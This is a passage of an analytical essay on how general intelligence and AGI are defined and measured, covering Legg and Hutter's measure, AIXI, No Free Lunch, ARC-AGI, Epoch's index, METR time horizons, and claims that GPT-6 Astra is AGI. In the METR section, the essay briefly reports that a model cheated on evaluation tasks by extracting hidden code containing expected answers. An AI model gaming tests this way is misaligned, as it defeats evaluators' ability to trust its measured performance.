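Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That ranking seems right for a measure of breadth. Legg and Hutter also think a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain handles information from the human senses.

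The weights make the score a poor guide to the tasks people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the ones at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. If the shortest description of chess and an opponent took 1,000 digits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Running a company or doing research would presumably take far longer to describe.

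The weights also depend on the programming language in which the environments are described. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but each extra binary digit in *K* halves an environment's weight, so a 100-digit translator could change the weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that switching languages could change how agents rank, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. Hutter was later more critical, and in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) he and Leike proved that the measure is "entirely subjective" if the language is unrestricted.

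Some critics reject the weighting principle itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the formula. But without Occam's razor, the definition needs another reason to weight some environments more than others.

### AIXI and the cost of perfection

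AIXI, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action across these environments and takes the first step of the best one.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter thought a program could still eventually settle on the action AIXI would choose, though no one could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can do this for AIXI itself, but that one can for a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

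Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which competes only with programs of at most *l* binary digits that take at most *t* steps per action. It works as follows:

1. Check every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program within the size limit that comes with a proof that it never overestimates its own future reward.
2. Before each action, run all of these programs for up to *t* steps. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward.
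3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

If any program within the limits behaves intelligently and can prove its estimates, AIXI*tl* does at least as well by that standard. But AIXI*tl* has to run about 2ˡ programs, so each action takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and each program takes a single step. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking the proofs beforehand would take far longer.

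Like Aaronson's table of all possible conversations, AIXI*tl* shows that a program with some ability exists but does not provide a usable one. Hutter accepted that AIXI*tl* could run only in toy environments, and suggested scaling AIXI down by considering fewer kinds of environment. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built a practical learning agent directly inspired by AIXI, but an agent that fits into a real computer cannot be the best across all environments, as AIXI is claimed to be.

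AIXI can be perfect because its definition ignores computing time. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, a common form of encryption. Someone with only the public key can decrypt a message by finding the key's two prime factors. This rule is short, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it, but an ordinary computer would take an impractically long time to follow it. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of universal intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes universal intelligence unsuitable for judging how much the computational difficulty of problems limits a real machine.

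### The No Free Lunch theorem

The best-known argument against all-purpose learners averages over all possible problems, giving each the same weight. According to the version David Wolpert published in 1996 for learning from examples, every learning method has the same average accuracy on cases it hasn't seen.

To see why, suppose a visitor to a town knows whether a shop opened on Monday and Tuesday, and has to guess whether it will open on Wednesday. There are eight possible patterns of open and closed days. The table compares a visitor who guesses that Wednesday will be like Tuesday with one who guesses the opposite.

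| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Same as Tuesday | Opposite of Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Right | Wrong |
| Open | Open | Closed | Wrong | Right |
| Open | Closed | Open | Wrong | Right |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Right | Wrong |
| Closed | Open | Open | Right | Wrong |
| Closed | Open | Closed | Wrong | Right |
| Closed | Closed | Open | Wrong | Right |
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Right | Wrong |

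Each method is right four times out of eight, and no method can do better. For any two days the visitor has seen, exactly two patterns remain, one with the shop open on Wednesday and one with it closed. Because the evidence is the same in both cases, the visitor makes the same guess, which is right in one and wrong in the other. The same pairing works for larger problems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the pairing in terms of an "inverse": wherever a method does well, there is a matching problem on which it does badly.

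The theorem counts only unseen cases because a method could otherwise gain credit just for reproducing its training data (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). It also treats all problems as equally likely, an assumption that doesn't hold for real shops. Suppose the shop has a 40% chance of opening on all three days and a 40% chance of staying closed throughout, and the other six patterns share the remaining 20% equally. Guessing that Wednesday will be like Tuesday is then right about 87% of the time, and guessing the opposite about 13%.

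Most data people want to learn from has regularities of this kind. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible, and that neural networks are also biased toward patterns of low complexity. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, had a useful inductive bias even on tabular data unrelated to images.

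Wolpert anticipated the objection that the world isn't uniform. He answered that unequal weights could favour one method as easily as another, so preferring a particular method requires a reason to think the weights suit it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that equal weights need a reason too, which is fair because the theorem doesn't establish what the world is like. The past success of looking for simple patterns can't convince someone who doubts all predictions from past cases, because expecting that success to continue is itself such a prediction.

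But nobody who argues about AI doubts them that thoroughly. If every pattern were equally likely, people couldn't learn anything about unseen cases either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people. It also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight and so allows some agents to do better than others.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

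The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, made the remark in the title on a podcast. He said that people use the term "general intelligence" for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

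Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hassabis also called it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

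The Turing-machine argument is correct but shows little. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program one step at a time, but many programs have too many steps for this to be practical. Finding the shortest tour of 20 cities with the Held–Karp method takes about 400 million steps. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 13 years, while a computer takes less than half a second. Nearly any programmable computer is also an approximate Turing machine, including home computers from the 1970s, which nobody considers generally intelligent.

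Hassabis spoke of learning, not just following a program, but learning is also easy with unlimited time, because a short program could try every possible program in turn until one fitted the data. The difference between a person and an old home computer is how much each can learn in a realistic time, which Turing's theory doesn't measure.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They write that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, finite time, memory and attention let people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is certainly true if we count every possible problem. For example, one kind of problem is to apply a rule that gives a yes or no answer to each combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. Writing out the answers for one such rule takes 2⁶⁰ binary digits,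 or about 144,000 terabytes. Most of these rules have no shorter description, so no brain could store even one of those.

But almost all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, and no data centre could learn many of them either. LeCun makes much the same point about patterns in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He says that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, and that No Free Lunch rules out a completely general intelligence. This argument refutes the idea of a mind that learns everything efficiently, but Hassabis wasn't defending that idea. It also leaves open how many of the learnable, useful tasks people can do.

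LeCun's example of a $30 gadget that can beat a person at chess shows that people are far from the best possible players. It doesn't show that they lack general intelligence, because how many tasks a system can learn is a separate question from how well it does each one, and people can learn chess and thousands of other games. Hassabis's strongest evidence is therefore the range of things people have learned to do that evolution could not have selected for, such as designing aircraft.

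The two men disagree less about AI than the exchange suggests. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He objects to calling that level "general" and rejects the belief that present language models are the way to reach it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues proposed to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of success is how fast the system learns new skills.

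They argue that a useful goal for AI research has to meet three criteria:

- It must be feasible.
- It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be general really has to be general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

By these criteria, they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because people aren't general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, as impossible to assess without an ever-growing list of tests.

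The objection to Legg and Hutter rests on a misreading of their formula. Universal intelligence is a scale, and an agent can have a score on it without doing well in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the formula emphasises ability over adaptability. But the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure tests how quickly it learns from past data. A better reason to look for another measure is that this one can't be computed.

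The consistency criterion depends on taking "general" literally. People call a hospital general even though it can't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, since believing that people are fully general could lead researchers to aim only at copying them. That is a good reason to look beyond human abilities, but a definition of general intelligence can include abilities people lack and still use the word "general".

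SAI also has trouble meeting the criterion of assessability, because a learning speed means little until someone chooses the tasks. Suppose system A takes one day to learn each of 90 tasks and 100 days to learn each of 10 others, while system B takes five days to learn any task. Over all 100 tasks, A averages 10.9 days and B averages five. If the 10 tasks that A learns slowly don't matter, A is five times as fast. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside human ability to those with "utility" but don't define the word. They say that its exact meaning hardly affects their argument, but in this example, which system is better depends on that meaning.

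SAI isn't obviously more feasible than the goals it would replace. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would be general in the ordinary sense and would exceed what human-level definitions of AGI require. Goldfeder and colleagues think adaptation makes the goal realistic because the system doesn't need every skill in advance. But it would still need a way of learning that works across all those tasks.

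The paper makes a stronger case for specialisation as an engineering strategy. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. The paper concludes that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because specialised systems do no better on average than other systems when all problems count equally. The paper also acknowledges that a model shared across related problems can learn things that help with all of them.

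A general model can also produce specialists, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it wrote custom algorithms for Rybin's optimisation problems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something similar, that a broad system could match a specialist by sending different tasks to different internal parts. But once they accept this, a developer can no longer use their argument to decide whether to build one system or many.

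The SAI paper suggests that SAI may need models that predict an abstract state of the world rather than the next token, partly because a language model's errors compound as its output gets longer. Errors do compound, but the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution showed that voting on each step can control them. The paper says that SAI as a goal doesn't depend on this prediction about architecture.

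### Generality relative to a set of tasks

A proposal from January 2026 keeps the term AGI but requires anyone who uses it to specify what they mean. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker has specified four things:

- the family of tasks
- the distribution, meaning how often each task comes up
- the measure of performance
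- the budget of time, memory, data and tools

A system counts as AGI, relative to those choices, if it satisfies nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to have at least a stated probability of performing well enough on a task drawn at random from the distribution. Others require it to adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and accurately judge its chances of success.

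Majumdar proves that a system can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then compares a distribution containing only the first with a distribution containing only the second. This shows that the distribution matters, but not how much a realistic change in it would matter.

The proof of a further theorem, that an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can remove a system's AGI status, works only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a system may fail on 5% of tasks. If it fails on 4%, moving 2% of the weight onto a task it can't do raises its failure rate to 5.9%, and it no longer qualifies. If it fails on 1%, no shift of up to four percentage points can take it past the limit. How much change a system can tolerate therefore depends on how far its failure rate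 is below the limit.

Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. He concludes that no procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that it makes no sense to plan for self-improvement that relies on a system certifying its own generality. But his systems have to stay within resource limits, and an evaluator can run a time-limited program until its time is up. The evaluator can also estimate reliability from a sample. If a system fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the chosen distribution, its true failure rate is very probably between about 1% and 3%. A system can also improve itself without certifying its generality. For example, if it writes a faster training program, it can check the improvement by timing it.

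The undecidability argument therefore adds little, but the requirement to specify the tasks and the budget is sound. LeCun and Hassabis differ on both. LeCun counts all possible problems and insists on realistic limits on time and memory, which makes people seem narrow. People seem general in Hassabis's argument because he removes those limits when he compares brains to Turing machines, and counts only tasks that people have taken up when he discusses chess and aircraft.

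Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they don't specify the tasks and how to judge them. A forecaster can avoid this by specifying both. For example, anyone could check in 2030 whether this forecast was right: "by 2030 an AI system will complete 95% of the jobs on this list, each for less than a person would charge."

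## Definitions tied to people, work and learning, applied to one model

Most working definitions of AGI start from people, which avoids having to count every possible task. They refer to the mental work people can do, the jobs employers pay them for, or how efficiently they learn. The earliest known use of the term, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, also started from people. Writing about nanotechnology and international security, he used it for AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that needs a human mind. Few people noticed his use of the term. It spread after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as a title for a book about machines with broad abilities.

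### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only makes lawyers twice as fast doesn't qualify, however much money it earns. The definition once had legal weight because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft referred to AGI.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the choice can change whether a system meets the definition. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 lawyers who earn $150,000 each. An AI system that outperforms the clerks but not the lawyers can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 23% of wages.

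The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. If roughly that share is open to software without a robot body, the software could outperform everyone at all of those jobs and still fall short of "most" work, whether measured by jobs or by wages. Anyone who thinks a chatbot could meet OpenAI's definition has to exclude physical work or count the paperwork in physical jobs separately.

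OpenAI's closest test is GDPval, which it published in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine industries and include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Even a perfect result would show less than the charter requires, because each task comes with full instructions and ends with one delivery, whereas people in real jobs often have to find out what the client wants and adjust when the client's needs change.

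### Matching people's mental abilities

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They then rank it by comparison with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
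| Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert AGI | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso AGI | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The word "skilled" matters because most of the public would score zero on a task like translating Norwegian into Japanese, so the comparison is with people who know both languages. Morris and colleagues counted the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. They put autonomy on a separate scale, so a company could offer an Expert AGI only as a tool that answers questions. But they did not fix the list of tasks, so people can dispute whether a system has reached any level above the first.

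Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) supplies part of the missing list by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. An evaluator would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, then report where the system falls in the human range. The result is a profile across the faculties rather than a single overall verdict. For example, a system might do better than 99% of people at reasoning but better than only 20% at learning.

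*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, each weighted 10%. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
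| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate domain scores are more useful than the total, which depends on a convention of weighting the domains equally. Doubling the weight of mathematics would raise GPT-5's total to about 61%, while doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to about 52%. The total can also mislead near the top of the scale. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, yet it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next.

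### Learning as efficiently as people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account the knowledge it starts with, the experience it gets and how unfamiliar the new tasks are.

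His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure it with unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

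The claim "Humans can solve 100% of the tasks" is about people as a group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version and together solved all of them. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. A task that two people in ten can solve therefore meets this standard, although most people could not solve it.

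The definitions differ on nearly every choice that a definition of AGI has to make:

| Definition | Does or learns | Which tasks | Compared with whom | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Does | Most economically valuable work | People, without saying which | Required |
| DeepMind's levels | Does, including learning new skills | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | On a separate scale |
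| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Both | Ten mental faculties | A representative sample of adults | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Both | Ten mental domains | A well-educated adult | Not required |
| ARC Prize | Learns | Any skill a human can acquire | People's learning efficiency | Not in the definition, though ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions |

### What one number can show

It is also possible to put off the choice of definition and ask whether a model's scores on different tests go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman did this with schoolchildren in 1904. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general factor explained part of the pattern. The research group Epoch AI does something similar for AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope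 *a*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. If a test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives a model with an ECI of 150 a score of 12%, a model at 160 a score of 50% and a model at 166 a score of 77%. The method can compare models scored on different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

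When one number per model predicts scores on many tests fairly well, ability is partly general, in the sense that a model's maths results help predict its coding results. This may be because newer models have usually had more computing power and better data, which improve almost everything at once. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both grow with age. Differences in what models are good at are easier to find among models of the same period. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern in 2025, which he called "Claudiness". Some models, especially Anthropic's, were better at working as agents than their overall ability predicted, and worse at maths and vision.

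GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the single number can hide. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall ECI | Software engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | below 170 |

A company that chose a model for programming by overall score would have picked the one that was weaker at programming. The estimates also change. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Astra at 169.

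The ranking also depends on which tests go into the index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, ranks the same two models in the opposite order, with 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra. A model can also do well on a family of tests until the format changes. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took the first two scores as evidence of a general ability to learn would have expected a much higher third score.

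An index made of test scores can't cover work that nobody has turned into a test. Its scale also doesn't measure how useful a gain is. Four more points might make no difference to a task that a model already does well, or might turn a useless assistant into a usable one. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on the ECI when Hong (2026) reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

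### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". He said people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

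Brockman's other remarks were less definite. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

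This is a prediction about what people will call AGI, and it could come true without anyone agreeing on a definition. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but it came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

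### Two scores on the same games

Astra's most widely reported result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize also recorded a score of 62.7%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a test. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

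| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

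Astra's 99.9% score is the better guide to what the product can do, because OpenAI's customers can use the memory features. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, since the standard harness tests every company's model in the same way. That score also matters to the claim about AGI, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

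ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median excludes people who gave up.

The result is different when measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,400 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. An action count also starts when the game starts, so it excludes any earlier training on similar games. Chollet's definition would include that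 experience.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize listed four newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with scores of 97% or more, so the test no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

### Astra at work

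OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on computer use, office work, coding and academic tests. The last column of the table gives the best score OpenAI listed for another company's model.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
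| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |

Astra led on most of these tests, but OpenAI's definition compares AI with people, and OpenAI's tables list no human scores. A score of 41.4% on professional tasks could be better or worse than a typical office worker's. GDPval does compare AI with people, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

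Progress was also uneven in independent tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on simulated projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor. If the ratings work as they do in chess, it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. But the quality of its presentations fell. On a test of factual knowledge, the rate at which it guessed when it didn't know the answer fell from 92% to 51%. Because it still guesses in about half of those cases, someone needs to check its facts, which counts against it under a definition that requires high autonomy.

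### Longer tasks and higher reliability

An employer also needs to know how often a system will succeed at a task that would take a person a day. METR, an independent evaluator, rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

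METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the estimate comes from fitting a logistic curve to successes and failures on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve amounts to

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In its first study, METR found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so *k* is about 0.86, and the same curve then gives the horizon for any other reliability.

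Astra's predecessor makes a useful example. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours at 50%, according to eWeek (2026). The other rows follow from the curve:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 90% | about 53 minutes |
| 99% | about 3 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. But whatever Astra's 50% horizon is, its 80% horizon would be a fifth as long on a curve of this shape. The starting figure is uncertain too. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure. Counting it as success gives more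 than 270 hours, but METR considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours.

Horizons seem to shrink even faster on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At 80% reliability, the horizon OpenAI measured internally is only about 12 minutes. That figure follows from a calculation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that an estimate of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark trends, is 133 times as long as OpenAI's own. These results describe the agents OpenAI uses internally, not Astra in particular, but they are the closest evidence on how such a model performs in a workplace.

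Naam's earlier argument about protein folding held up poorly, but his argument here is stronger because it uses measurements. Still, part of the fall may have little to do with the agents. If 15% of research tasks are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the idea doesn't work, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. It can do that only if the tasks are very short.

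Tasks that need judgment are a further weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers some of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on automatically checked coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about the parts of a job that can't be checked automatically.

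### Whether Astra is AGI

Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's charter allow failures, as long as the system does well enough on most tasks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed a test of ten very different tasks, and they would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

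Other researchers set the bar low enough that models passed it well before Astra. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They ask for breadth across many domains and enough depth in each. They don't require a system to be perfect, since no person is, or to know everything or think the way people do. They want us to infer intelligence in machines as we do in other people, from what they say and do. Part of their evidence is a Turing test in which judges who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

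Their argument works against anyone who demands that a machine do everything, since people can't do everything either. But its conclusion has few practical consequences. If GPT-4.5 was already AGI, the term covers both systems that could hold a good conversation and systems that can prove famous conjectures, so an employer or a regulator would still have to ask which kind they had.

Under the definitions above, the evidence on Astra comes out as follows:

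| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, all work | Fails | It can't do most physical jobs |
| OpenAI's charter, computer-based work only | Undecided | The main results lack a comparison with people |
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Meets | Weaker chatbots met it in 2023 |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Undecided | It needs a comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks |
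| DeepMind's cognitive framework | No verdict | The framework gives a profile instead |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably fails | It relies on notes for long-term memory |
| ARC Prize | Undecided | It learned the games efficiently, but they cover few human skills |
| Chen and colleagues | Meets | They set the bar below Astra's level |

The judgment on Astra's memory could change depending on whether external aids count. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, and Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers through a scratchpad or through changes to its weights. He may be right for an employer's purposes. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds that can hide a missing ability, and their test is meant to measure the ability itself.

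### Objections to AGI as a goal

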